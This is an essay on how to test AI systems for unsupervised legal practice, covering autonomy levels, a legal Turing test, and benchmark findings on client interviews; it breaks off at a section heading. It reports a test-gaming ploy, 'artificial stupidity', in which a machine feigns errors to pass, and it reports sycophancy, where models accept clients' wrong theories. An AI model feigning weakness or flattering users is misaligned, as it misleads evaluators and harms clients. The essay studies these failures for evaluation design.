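# Testing whether AI can practice law without a supervising attorney, and where to set the threshold

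## Legal work, supervision and levels of autonomy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many of the things lawyers do, such as searching statutes and court decisions, drafting papers for filing and answering questions from people who have no lawyer. The Alabama State Bar, in *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, describes the technology as having "moved from novelty to daily utility" in legal practice. Practicing law in the United States requires a license, and the profession's rules mostly assume that a licensed lawyer checks an AI system's output before a client or a court relies on it.

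Doing without the supervising attorney could make legal help far cheaper. The lawyer Damien Riehl, in *A profession at the crossroads*, puts the share of consumers' legal needs that go unmet at 80 percent. But removing the attorney would also remove the person who catches the mistakes and answers for them. Deciding to let a system work alone therefore requires a test of how well it does the work and a threshold, the level of tested performance above which it may do a given task without attorney review. Lance Eliot (2020), in *Turing Test and the Practice of Law*, pointed out that the field of AI and law had no stated way to tell when a system was good enough to practice by itself.

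### What a lawyer does with a problem

Suppose a tenant in California pays $2,000 a month in rent. The landlord raises it to $2,500 without as many days' warning as the law requires. The tenant then misses a month's rent, and the landlord serves a notice to pay $2,500 within three days or move out. After the three days pass, the landlord sues to evict the tenant through unlawful detainer, a fast type of lawsuit in California.

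The tenant may well think the case is lost, since the rent is overdue. A lawyer reads the same papers using the four steps of legal reasoning. The first is to find the *issue*, the legal question that decides the outcome, and here it lies in the notice. The *rule* comes from a statute and earlier decisions. The statute requires the notice to state "the amount which is due", as quoted in Justia's text of *Valov v. Tank* (1985). A ruling on Counsel Stack (2021) repeats the courts' position that a landlord must comply strictly with the notice requirements and has no eviction case without a valid notice. The *application* compares the facts with the rule. The rent increase never lawfully took effect, so $2,000 was due, but the landlord demanded $2,500. The *conclusion* is that the notice is defective and the landlord cannot use it to evict the tenant.

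One California trial court decided a case in much this way, according to the appeal decision on FindLaw. It held that the landlord had no right to impose an unlimited increase on the spouse of the original occupant, that the three-day notice therefore overstated the rent, and that the tenant should win. Most of the difficulty was in the application step. Before the court could apply the rule about notices, it had to decide whether the increase was lawful, which meant examining the wording and history of a rent statute and a Family Code section on spouses' debts. Rules can also be unclear in borderline cases. In *Valov*, the trial court accepted a landlord's notice that gave a formula for working out the rent instead of the usual figure, although many decisions had demanded a precise sum.

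The case also involves work beyond legal reasoning. The tenant has ten court days after receiving the papers to file a response, according to Disability Rights California's self-help guide, *Eviction*. California Courts' *Defenses you can use in an eviction court case* lists a notice based on an improper rent increase as a possible defense and directs tenants to the official answer form. A lawyer would also ask whether the defense is worth raising, since the tenant still owes $2,000, the landlord can serve a correct notice next week, and a payment plan might help this tenant more than winning over a defective notice.

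### The license, and the lawyer who answers for the work

A state grants a law license, usually after a law degree, an examination and a character check, and can revoke it. Clients can seldom recognize bad legal advice until it has harmed them, so the state screens would-be lawyers and disciplines those who practice badly. A license also brings duties, including competence, confidentiality and candor toward the court.

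Rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) protect this arrangement by forbidding people without a license to do the work. In many states, as Riehl explains, that means preparing legal documents for others and giving legal advice. Anyone may give legal *information*. Telling a tenant that a notice must state the amount due is information; telling this tenant that this notice is defective is advice, because it applies the law to particular facts. A model definition from the American Bar Association, which Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, quotes at length, lists four acts as the practice of law:

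- advising people about their legal rights or responsibilities;
- selecting, drafting or completing legal documents that affect those rights;
- representing a person before a court or similar body, which includes preparing and filing papers;
- negotiating legal rights on a person's behalf.

A system that handled the tenant's case from start to finish would do at least three of them. How UPL rules apply to software is in dispute.

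A licensed lawyer may use human or mechanical help, provided the lawyer supervises it. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers who use AI remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Besides catching made-up material, they must keep control of strategy and exercise independent judgment on everything that goes into the representation. They owe more oversight when a system does more by itself, and they must reassess the system from time to time because updates change it. The bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would expressly include in a lawyer's duty of candor verifying that every authority cited to a court exists and that the filing does not misstate it or take it out of context.

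A supervising attorney reviewing the tenant's answer would look up each cited decision and read enough of it to confirm that it concerns notices. The attorney would compare the $2,500 with the notice, ask how and when the landlord announced the increase, count the court days, and decide whether the defense serves the client. The attorney would then sign the answer. If the answer is wrong, the court can sanction the attorney, the bar can impose discipline, and the client can sue.

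Bar associations have not agreed on what the lawyer supervises. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) covers chatbots and AI agents that take in new clients. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion requires the lawyer to supervise the company providing the service and does not count the software as an "assistant" under the rule. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, has separate guidelines for supervising automated systems, for AI with authority to act, and for systems that face the public. The choice matters in practice because a lawyer can question a human assistant about a doubtful paragraph but supervises a vendor largely through contracts, documentation and testing.

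### Language models, agents and invented citations

Most of these systems use a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text in response to requests. An agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them. It can plan a series of steps, search a database, and fill in and send a form without a person prompting each step. The State Bar of California forbids lawyers from letting an agent give legal advice, file papers or act as a representative without meaningful lawyer supervision and review.

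An invented citation refers to a case or statute that does not exist. A model has learned what citations look like, so it can generate a plausible case name, volume number and page for a decision that no court issued. The error is embarrassing but easy to find, since anyone with a legal database can search for the case.

Other errors come from real sources. Tenant Law Group's *Resources for California Tenants Facing an Unlawful Detainer* (2025) still gives tenants five days to respond to an eviction suit, while the Disability Rights California guide gives ten court days. A system that had picked up the shorter period could cite the law firm's handout for it. That mistake makes the tenant hurry, but overstating the deadline could cause a tenant to lose their home by default judgment. A lawyer who checked only that the cited sources exist would miss either error.

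### Eliot's seven levels

People who describe legal software as "autonomous" may mean anything from a good search engine to a system that replaces a law firm. To make such claims more precise, Eliot adapted the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The adapted scale distinguishes automation, which assists a human who does the legal reasoning, from autonomy, in which the system reasons about the law without human aid and about as well as a person versed in it.

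| Level | Name | Eliot's examples or scope | Status in 2020, according to Eliot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning that analyze legal problems | Mainly prototypes and research |
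| 4 | Domain autonomous | One specific legal domain | None as yet |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | All legal domains | None as yet |
| 6 | Superhuman | Beyond human legal reasoning | Indeterminate |

The important division is between Levels 3 and 4, where the system stops assisting a lawyer and becomes what Eliot calls a legal advisor. Eliot concedes that "semi-autonomous" is an imprecise label that vendors could easily abuse, but reluctantly keeps Level 3 because some systems do fall between ordinary software and independent reasoning. Eliot offers no formula for distinguishing Level 1 from Level 2 or Level 2 from Level 3, relying instead on a test of reasonableness, and suggests that a standards body might one day certify products. The scale excludes fractional levels such as 2.5, and its steps are unequal in size.

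A level applies to a task, not to a whole law office. In one afternoon, the tenant's lawyer might take notes by hand (Level 0), type the answer in a word processor (Level 1) and find the decisions with a natural-language search (Level 2).

The scale is dated in one respect. It runs from competence in one field of law to competence in all of them, as if systems acquired breadth last. A general-purpose language model has breadth from the start and will respond as readily to a question about shipping or tax as to one about evictions. But Level 5 requires reasoning at a human standard in every field, which is much harder than producing a response in each. A current chatbot may therefore look like Level 5 in its range, while its performance on a particular task still has to be shown to meet Level 4.

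### The domain within which a system may work alone

Level 4 depends on the *operational design domain*, an idea that Eliot took from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard for levels of driving automation. The domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to function, which can include places, road types, weather, speeds and times of day. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

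A legal version for the tenant's case might cover answers to nonpayment evictions from private housing, in California's courts, for tenants who received the papers no more than five court days ago. Such boundaries are hard to draw because, as Eliot notes, the law has no agreed list of domains. One can divide it by subject (family law, tax, immigration) or by type of work (research, drafting, discovery), and then divide each part further. A developer could keep narrowing the domain until autonomy in it was trivial.

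SAE International gives the real example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades because barriers keep out anything unexpected. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is harder to engineer, even though it still needs a human ready to take over. The standard therefore describes a feature by both its level and its domain. Likewise, a buyer or regulator learns very little from "Level 4 in law" without knowing the domain.

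A domain also needs limits that the system can detect. Driving features at Levels 3 and 4 must monitor their own limits and not operate beyond them, and a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe condition, such as a stop at the roadside, if no human steps in. The eviction system would need to detect, for example, that a tenant lives in subsidized housing and falls under rules it was not built for. But stopping is less safe in court than on the road. If the system stops on the ninth court day, the deadline still falls on the tenth, and a tenant who files nothing can lose automatically. A test therefore has to examine when the system hands over a case, as well as whether it does.

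The driving standard is also difficult to borrow from because its levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, so the level records what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and does not imply that the feature is safe. Eliot wanted the legal scale to help law firms compare products and to expose false claims, which requires measuring performance. Eliot proposed a legal form of the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine's answers from a human expert's.

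### Capability, permission and review

Discussions of levels tend to confuse what a system can do, what the rules permit it to do, and whether a lawyer reviews its output. Under the driving standard, a car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even if the tests require a driver to watch it and intervene. Similarly, a system might draft the tenant's answer perfectly every time in an office where an attorney checks each draft. Whether an attorney checks the drafts therefore doesn't show whether the system needs checking.

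Defining autonomous practice by review alone is useful for testing and regulation, though it has some uncomfortable results. Under this definition, practice is autonomous when legal work reaches a client, court or opponent without a lawyer having reviewed that particular output.

Suppose the tenant's lawyer has a system draft the answer and signs it without reading it. The work is nominally supervised, and the lawyer is responsible for all of it. But nobody has reviewed it, so the system is in fact working autonomously, without permission and with unknown capability. In New York, the lawyer would also be certifying that the answer contains no fabricated cases or statutes, under a court rule in force since June 1, 2026, according to the rule tracker Legal AI Governance. The published summary of the driving standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving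 Automation Systems* (2021), treats inattention similarly. It defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. A lawyer's signature shows who is responsible, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked the work. Error counts from signed filings, if used to measure how well "AI with supervision" performs, may therefore include a good deal of unsupervised AI work. Opposing counsel may even end up doing the checking. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) concerns whether a lawyer must identify misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court, and when the lawyer must report an opponent who failed to correct AI output.

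Tulare County Superior Court's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction)* (2026), a packet for tenants, refers them to LawHelp Interactive, a free service that completes court forms using guided interview questions. No attorney has to see the finished form before the tenant files it. If completing a legal document is legal work, as the American Bar Association's definition has it, this software is practicing autonomously with a court's encouragement, even though it belongs near the bottom of Eliot's scale. This is tolerable because a lawyer can review the program in advance. Where a program follows fixed branches, the same answers always produce the same form, so a lawyer can check the questions and branches once for all users. A language model can't be checked this way because its outputs are, in the State Bar of California's phrase, "probabilistic, not deterministic", and two tenants who describe the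 same facts in different words may receive different advice.

The tenant could also skip both the lawyer and the form program, paste the landlord's papers into a chatbot and ask what to do. Riehl observes that language models readily apply a statute to a user's own facts, which is the traditional mark of legal advice, and usually add a disclaimer that they are not giving any. The disclaimer may affect whether the chatbot is permitted to do this, but it does not make the chatbot more capable or provide any review. The tenant reads the output and can correct a wrong rent figure, but is in no position to check the legal rule, having gone to the chatbot to learn it. The fact that people use chatbots without a lawyer therefore does not show that chatbots have reached Level 4.

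A firm whose attorney reviews only a sample of the AI's work is the hardest to classify. Such a firm might send tenants 1,000 AI-written advice letters a month and have an attorney read one in fifty, chosen at random. The attorney reads 20 letters, and the other 980 go out unread, which makes the AI's work on them autonomous. If 2 percent of all the letters contain a serious error, that is 20 letters a month, and there is about a two in three chance that the attorney reads none of them. The practice falls short of California's guidance, which insists on review of all outputs. It is still better than reading nothing, because after a year the attorney will have read 240 letters and the firm will have a rough estimate of how often the system errs. Sampling is a form of testing, and it may be a sensible way to monitor a system that has already passed a stricter test.

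## The Turing test for legal reasoning and the role of the questioner

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950, hoping to avoid an argument about what thinking is. A questioner exchanges messages with two hidden participants, one human and one machine, and then tries to identify the machine. The questioner may ask for anything that takes thought, such as a poem or a chess move. If the questioner can't tell which is the machine, it has matched the human at whatever the questions required, and no one has had to examine how it works.

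Eliot adapts the game to law by separating it into nine elements. The first three are the parties, namely the questioner (whom Eliot calls the inquirer), a human participant, and the AI legal reasoner. The human sets the standard and has to make a sincere effort, while the AI may use any technology. The next two elements are the queries and the answers, which are both open-ended, so the questioner can invent a new question in response to the last reply. The sixth is the rules, and Turing gave almost none. In theory a questioner could ask a single question or ignore one participant, and Eliot thinks a five-minute limit would make any result suspect. The seventh is observers, who can make the outcome more credible if their presence doesn't affect it. The eighth is the conclusion, in which the questioner states which participant is the AI. The ninth is an optional reverse test, in which the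 questioner looks for the human instead, or the human tries to pass for the machine.

How demanding these elements should be depends on the system's level of autonomy. Systems at Levels 0 to 2 only assist a lawyer, so Eliot marks the test as not applicable to them. The grid below covers Level 3 and above.

| Element | Level 3, semi-autonomous | Level 4, one domain | Level 5, all domains | Level 6, superhuman |
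|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Expert preferred | Expert in the domain | Multiple experts | Topmost experts |
| Human participant | Expert | Expert in the domain | Multiple experts | Topmost experts |
| AI reasoner | Minimal | Domain specific | All domains | All domains and beyond |
| Queries | Minimal | Domain specific | All domains | All domains and beyond |
| Answers | Minimal | Domain specific | All domains | All domains and beyond |
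| Rules | Minimal | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Observers | Open | Law specialists | Law professionals | Lawyers and others |
| Conclusion | "Notable" at most | Pass in the domain only | Full pass | Exemplary pass |
| Reverse test | Useful but not substantive | Useful in the domain | Useful overall | Useful overall |

At Level 3 the test is diagnostic. Eliot doesn't expect a semi-autonomous system to pass, but the attempt may show its developers what to improve. The first full test comes at Level 4 and is restricted to the stated domain. At Level 6, people would be writing questions for a system more capable than themselves, and Eliot suggests using legal problems that human lawyers have failed to solve. A system that reasons better than every lawyer ought to be easy to pick out, so one that blends in with the top experts has shown Level 5 performance at most.

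Eliot calls the grid a strawman, meaning a first draft for others to improve, and suggests that numerical scores or weights might replace its labels. Something would have to replace them, because "rigorous" rules could mean ten questions or ten thousand, and the grid specifies no number of trials or pass mark.

### From a pass to permission

Eliot leaves open what should follow from a pass. To get from there to permission to work alone, somebody would have to argue roughly like this:

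1. An expert questioner cannot tell the system's answers from those of a lawyer who knows the domain.
2. So the system's answers are as good as the lawyer's.
3. So the system would serve real clients as well as the lawyer does.
4. The lawyer may work unsupervised, so the system may too.

Chance makes the opening premise harder to establish than it looks. Eliot observes that a questioner who tosses a coin will sometimes name the wrong participant, and the system then passes without having shown anything. The probability of this in a single trial is one half. Repeating the trial helps, but it takes many repetitions.

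Suppose the test has 20 separate trials, each with a fresh eviction problem, and the organizers randomly assign the lawyer and the system to the labels X and Y. The questioner identifies the machine correctly in 10 trials, which is what guessing would produce on average. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 27 percent to 73 percent. The result is therefore consistent with guessing, but also with an ability to spot the machine seven times in ten. To beat chance at the usual 5 percent significance level (two-sided), the questioner would need 15 correct answers out of 20, and a questioner whose true rate is 70 percent would fall short in nearly six tests out of ten.

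A short test is therefore easy to pass, which gives a developer a reason to keep it short. With 100 correct identifications in 200 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval narrows to about 43 to 57 percent, and the result begins to support a claim that the participants are hard to tell apart. The organizers should say beforehand how far from 50 percent would matter, in both directions, because a questioner who is right only a quarter of the time can distinguish the participants but is mistaking one for the other. The trials also have to be independent. Twenty questions to the same pair in one sitting are closer to a single trial, since a questioner who recognizes one participant's style in an early answer will recognize it in later ones.

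Even if the questioner can't tell the system from the lawyer, the system's answers may still be bad, because it can match a lawyer's mistakes as well as a lawyer's skill. If the human participant in the eviction test still believes that tenants have five days to respond, a system that gives the same wrong answer will blend in. Eliot describes a ploy that some call "artificial stupidity", in which a machine feigns human limitations, for instance by getting a long calculation slightly wrong. This is harmless in a parlor game, but a legal test that rewarded it would train systems to give clients worse answers.

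A system can also fail the Turing test by performing too well. If it lists every relevant decision on defective notices within seconds, with accurate page references, the questioner knows at once that it is a machine. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 288 lay people in the United Kingdom compared legal advice from a lawyer with advice from a language model. In one experiment, 110 participants told the two apart at a rate significantly above chance, so the model would have failed an imitation game with those questioners. In the other two, participants who didn't know the source said they were more willing to act on the model's advice. Neither result shows whose advice was correct. People may prefer a confident answer to a sound one, which is a reason not to base the pass mark on their preferences either.

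The comparison also depends on what the human participant may use. Purists want the human unaided, but then a questioner can identify the machine by asking for heavy calculation. Eliot would allow a computer but limit access to the AI being tested, since a lawyer who consults the same system turns the test into a comparison of the system with itself. That compromise was easier in 2020 than it is now, because lawyers use language models in ordinary work and a lawyer without one is no longer typical.

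To infer good service from good answers, we must also assume that the test resembles the work. In the game, the questioner presents a problem and reads the reply. The tenant's lawyer had to notice that the rent increase mattered, find out how the landlord had announced it, and get a form to court within ten court days. A system might answer all of an examiner's questions about notices correctly but fail to discover that its own client's notice is defective.

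Lawyers are allowed to work unsupervised because they hold a license and owe the duties that come with it, as well as because of the quality of their answers. A system that passes the test has neither the license nor the duties. It can also pose a different risk from a lawyer with the same error rate, because its mistakes spread differently. A lawyer who misreads a new statute harms their own clients until a colleague or a court points out the mistake, whereas a system may repeat the misreading for every tenant in the state who presents similar facts.

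Passing the Turing test is therefore weak evidence of legal competence, and failing it is hardly evidence of incompetence. Live questioning is still worth keeping because it prevents a system from relying on memorized answers, and so is hiding the source, which keeps the judge's opinion of machines from affecting the marks. But the judge should decide whether the advice is right instead of which respondent is the machine, because that matters much more to a client.

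### Who should ask the questions

Dropping the identification task improves the test by giving the questioner less to do. Eliot notes that the original setup makes one person prosecutor, judge and jury, and that questioners may be swayed by their own choice of questions, but Eliot does not pursue the problem.

It is better for one person to ask the questions, another to mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and a rule adopted in advance to determine the verdict from the marks. A questioner trying to unmask a machine will ask whatever exposes machines, which may have little to do with evictions. A questioner who has devised a trap about notice periods will tend to treat it as the main issue when marking the reply. Someone who decides when to stop the questioning can choose a moment that suits them. The division can't be complete, because the questioner has to understand the answers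 to follow them up.

Eliot's grid uses expert questioners at every level and includes people from outside the law only as observers, at Level 6. Omitting lay questioners is strange in a test of autonomy. A lawyer usually asks the questions when a system works under supervision, but at Level 4 and above a layperson, such as a tenant, might ask them.

An expert would ask whether a three-day notice demanding $2,500 is valid in California if the landlord raised the rent from $2,000 without giving the legally required notice. That question includes every material fact and nearly states the legal issue. The tenant might write, "I'm behind on rent and got a 3 day notice for $2,500. How long before I have to be out?" The tenant leaves out the increase because they don't know it matters. Nothing in the message is false, and a system could reply with an accurate eviction timeline but miss that the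 notice may be invalid.

An adversarial questioner tries to make the system fail. They might wait until the fourth message to mention that the apartment is subsidized, cite a decision that doesn't exist, or keep rejecting a correct answer until the system abandons it. This finds rare and serious faults that a thousand ordinary conversations might miss. But the adversary's success rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among tenants, because the adversary chose the cases for their difficulty.

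Having all three questioners present the same case would be especially informative because it could reveal faults that testing with experts alone would miss. If the system answers the expert correctly but misadvises the tenant, the fault is in how it gathers facts rather than in how it applies the law about notices.

### How much lay people leave out

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap directly in a small study. Sixteen Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, read the claims and facts of real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6 percent of the key facts and the others 68.1 percent, in messages of similar length. People in real disputes know their own affairs better than the students knew these cases, but they are also upset and have things to hide, so the real gap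 could be larger or smaller.

The same researchers gave incomplete consultations to three language models. The models told the user that essential information was missing in only 4.2 to 7.3 percent of cases, and predicted the verdict anyway in 34.4 to 41.3 percent. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites similar findings from outside law. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, models silently filled in omitted details and continued 41.1 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues found in the same year that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Those models are old by now, but the finding suggests that a model that reasons better will not necessarily be better at interviewing.

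Test designers can remove the problem without meaning to. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 50,000 real queries, filtered them for qualities including completeness and answerability, and rewrote unclear ones whose legal point seemed valuable. This is reasonable for comparing answers to well-posed questions, but a high score on the resulting test is little evidence of how well a system would handle the tenant's message above, which the filter might well have removed.

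### Testing whether a system finds the missing facts

The most direct approach is to remove facts on purpose. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in the consultation part of its benchmark, a fixed set of Chinese legal practice tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Legal experts turned real judgments into 60 client narratives, averaging 1,171 characters. They left out decisive facts and added contradictions, misleading subplots and concealed evidence. Clients may say that someone "defrauded" them when the facts don't amount to fraud.

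The system earns points by asking about missing facts. A fact that decides the nature of the case, such as whether a particular person signed the IOU for a disputed loan, is worth three points. A fact that substantially affects liability, compensation or the burden of proof is worth two points, and a detail is worth one. Each case has about nine such items. The system loses points for harmful, biased or vague questioning, and it loses all its points for the case if it suggests backdating a contract.

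In results published in January 2026, 24 models scored between 27.79 percent (Ernie 5.0) and 79.57 percent (GPT-5.2) of the available points on consultation. GPT-5 scored 78.71 percent on that task. On analyzing cases whose facts were already laid out, however, GPT-5 and Ernie 5.0 were nearly level, at 62.92 and 62.89 percent. Testing only case analysis would not have shown that Ernie 5.0 was far worse at finding out what a case was about.

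Even the top score doesn't show that a system asks about every decisive fact. In a case worth 15 points, a system still gets 80 percent if it asks about everything except one decisive fact, which for the tenant could be the old rent. Every narrative in PLawBench also has something missing, so the benchmark can't show whether a system stops asking questions once it has enough information.

LexPilot addresses this by pairing two consultations for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one missing facts critical to the dispute. The model has to recognize which kind it is reading. Claude Opus 5 did best among ten models, scoring 0.72 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two kinds. When Zhang and colleagues instructed models to ask a question about an incomplete case, Claude Opus 5 still failed to ask a single relevant and answerable question within two rounds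 in 25.83 percent of consultations. Models did worst in disputes over an amount of money, like the tenant's.

The LexPilot researchers then tested whether asking questions helped the models predict how the court ruled on each claim. They scored agreement with the court on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 from the incomplete consultation alone, 0.518 after up to three rounds of questions to a simulated client, and 0.646 from the complete version. Questioning therefore recovered about two-fifths of the agreement lost to the missing facts. In a further experiment, the model scored 0.386 when its questions missed the decisive facts, which was worse than asking no questions. The irrelevant answers apparently distracted the model or made it overconfident. A test that only counts questions would give credit for questions that made the predictions worse.

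### Clients who answer back

LexPilot's simulated client is a language model given a list of facts and told to answer what it is asked. Real clients can be wrong about the facts, and *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI systems handle this, using 461 cases from Chinese and US law. For each disputed fact, legal experts wrote down what the client believes and what the court found. The simulated client is given only the beliefs. The system under test interviews the client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo, which a panel of language models marks against both versions.

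Each case runs four times, with a client who has the same underlying beliefs but a different manner each time. The cooperative client volunteers information, the dependent client defers to the lawyer and doesn't know what matters, the withdrawn client gives short or evasive replies, and the adversarial client argues. The models did nearly as well with adversarial clients, who at least supply information when they argue, as with cooperative ones. They did noticeably worse with dependent and withdrawn clients. The tenant who assumes the case is lost is more likely to resemble the dependent client, so a test that used only cooperative clients would overstate how well a system serves that tenant.

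GPT-5.5 led the 26 models in the June 2026 results. It scored 0.837 out of 1 on covering the relevant facts, but only 0.576 on asking the questions that experts considered necessary and 0.541 on resolving the legal issues. A memo can include facts that the client happened to mention even if nobody checked the dates and documents behind them.

The benchmark also exposes sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. In one case, a worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on leaving the hospital and later believed that pressure from the factory made it invalid. The appeal court held that invalidity was the wrong legal ground and instead revoked the settlement as grossly unfair. The worker had signed before any disability assessment, unaware that the employer had applied the day before to have the injury recognized. Olmo 3, a small open model, accepted the client's theory, missed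 the sequence of dates and reported the payment as 40,000 yuan. Stronger models make a subtler version of this mistake. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 percent of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues because it had accepted the client's account of what the dispute was about.

Lawyers who read chatbot conversations have noticed that chatbots sometimes don't ask questions a lawyer would ask. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person problems based on 65 court cases and put them to 23 chatbots. Four attorneys each reviewed ten of the transcripts. One attorney found that chatbots didn't ask car-accident victims about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. When homeowners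 asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended options such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing attorney would first have asked about the homeowner's finances and whether delay would help.

The client in this study follows a script of three messages, so a chatbot that asks a sensible question never gets an answer. Readers can tell from the transcripts when a chatbot failed to ask, but not what it would have done with the reply. Between the first and second messages, 22 of the 23 chatbots became less likely to refer the user to a lawyer or legal aid organization, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A test that ended after one reply would have made them look more cautious than they are.

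Asking more questions can also put users at risk. An immigration attorney objected when a chatbot requested details of visa overstays and arrests. A lawyer would need the same facts, but professional confidentiality protects what clients tell their lawyers, and it did not cover these users. Test designers who award points for every fact a system elicits should also consider what information it collects and whether it needs it.

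### Real people at the keyboard

Simulated clients are cheap and repeatable, and DLawBench checked its own with some care. Human annotators identified the intended manner from excerpts with 96.9 percent accuracy. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but not whether real clients behave the same way. A frightened tenant, for example, can be open about the rent and evasive about a lodger in the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a system could learn to do well against the simulator without becoming a competent interviewer.

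Fewer studies examine lay people using chatbots on their own legal problems. Participants in *Objection Overruled!* read answers to prompts that the researchers had prepared with legal professionals, so the experiments measured their reactions to advice and not their ability to obtain it. Escher and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay users often did not verify what a chatbot told them, or used another chatbot to check it. They also cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI get worse results, but people with weak cases or no other help may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI caused the worse results.

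A better test of the eviction system would use participants with no legal training, who would receive the landlord's papers, the lease and a few text messages, but no summary. They would type whatever they liked. Afterwards, a lawyer who had read the whole file would check whether the rent increase had come up in the conversation and whether the participant knew what to file and by when. A comparison group could take the same papers to a lawyer. This costs much more than a simulation, so a developer might use simulated clients to find faults and use recruited participants only when deciding whether the system may work alone.

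## Which tasks a test must contain

The legal problems in the test should represent all the work the system would do without a lawyer, in roughly realistic proportions. The test should also include enough of the rare cases in which a mistake does serious harm.

These aims conflict. Suppose one in 100 tenants who come to an eviction service has already lost by default. Filing an answer no longer helps that tenant, who has to ask the court to set the judgment aside. A random sample of 200 tenants would contain two such cases on average, with a 13 percent chance of containing none. The designers therefore have to add some, which makes the plain average misleading. If the system gets 95 of 100 ordinary cases right and 60 of 100 default cases, it averages 77.5 percent on the test, but that figure doesn't reflect the real mix of tenants. Weighting the two results by how often each kind of case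 occurs gives about 94.7 percent, which barely reflects the system's failure with two in five of the people closest to losing their homes. The designers should report the two groups separately so that readers can see this failure rate.

### From short questions to client files

Early legal benchmarks tested much narrower tasks than legal practice involves. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, sorted by the kind of reasoning they require, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule or reaching a conclusion. Each task has at least 50 examples, most of them short. In one task, the model reads that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. It must then decide which covers Alice's sale of her bike to Bob for $50. In another, the model reads a post from a legal advice forum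 and decides whether it concerns public benefits.

LegalBench mostly tests reading comprehension. In 119 of its tasks, the model must interpret a text, often a contract clause, while only five tasks test whether it can recall a rule. For 112 tasks, a yes-or-no answer is enough. Guha and colleagues explain that most models could take in only a few pages when the project began, and that they chose questions with objectively correct answers. They also point out that LegalBench tests each step of reasoning separately, whereas a lawyer has to work through all the steps with the same set of facts.

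*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole chain of legal research. For each question, the system gets tools for searching the web and court decisions, has up to three hours, and must return an answer with its legal sources. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions on US law for Vals AI, a company that tests models. Each question took about four attorney-hours.

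Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reproduces one of the few public questions, which concerns a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. The hauler chose two trailers from a manufacturer and leased them through a finance company. The cooling failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the hauler stopped paying rent. The system has to work out that this is a "finance lease", a term that doesn't appear in the question, and that Virginia's commercial code requires the hauler to keep paying rent even though the cooling failed.

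The attorneys invented new fact patterns so that memorized answers would be less useful. Where the law might change, they told the system which date's law to apply. The questions include 116 that require reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict, and 66 that depend on whether a rule is still good law. But the attorneys included only questions whose answers other attorneys could agree on, which excludes strategy, client counseling, negotiation and many drafting choices. They had to leave out questions such as whether the tenant should fight over a defective notice or offer the landlord a payment plan.

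Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, moved from testing AI with questions to testing it with assignments. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) presents 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Harvey created them by breaking real client matters into the pieces of work that a partner at a large firm would give an associate. In each task of the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), the system receives a short instruction and a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of work.

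### One assignment from start to finish

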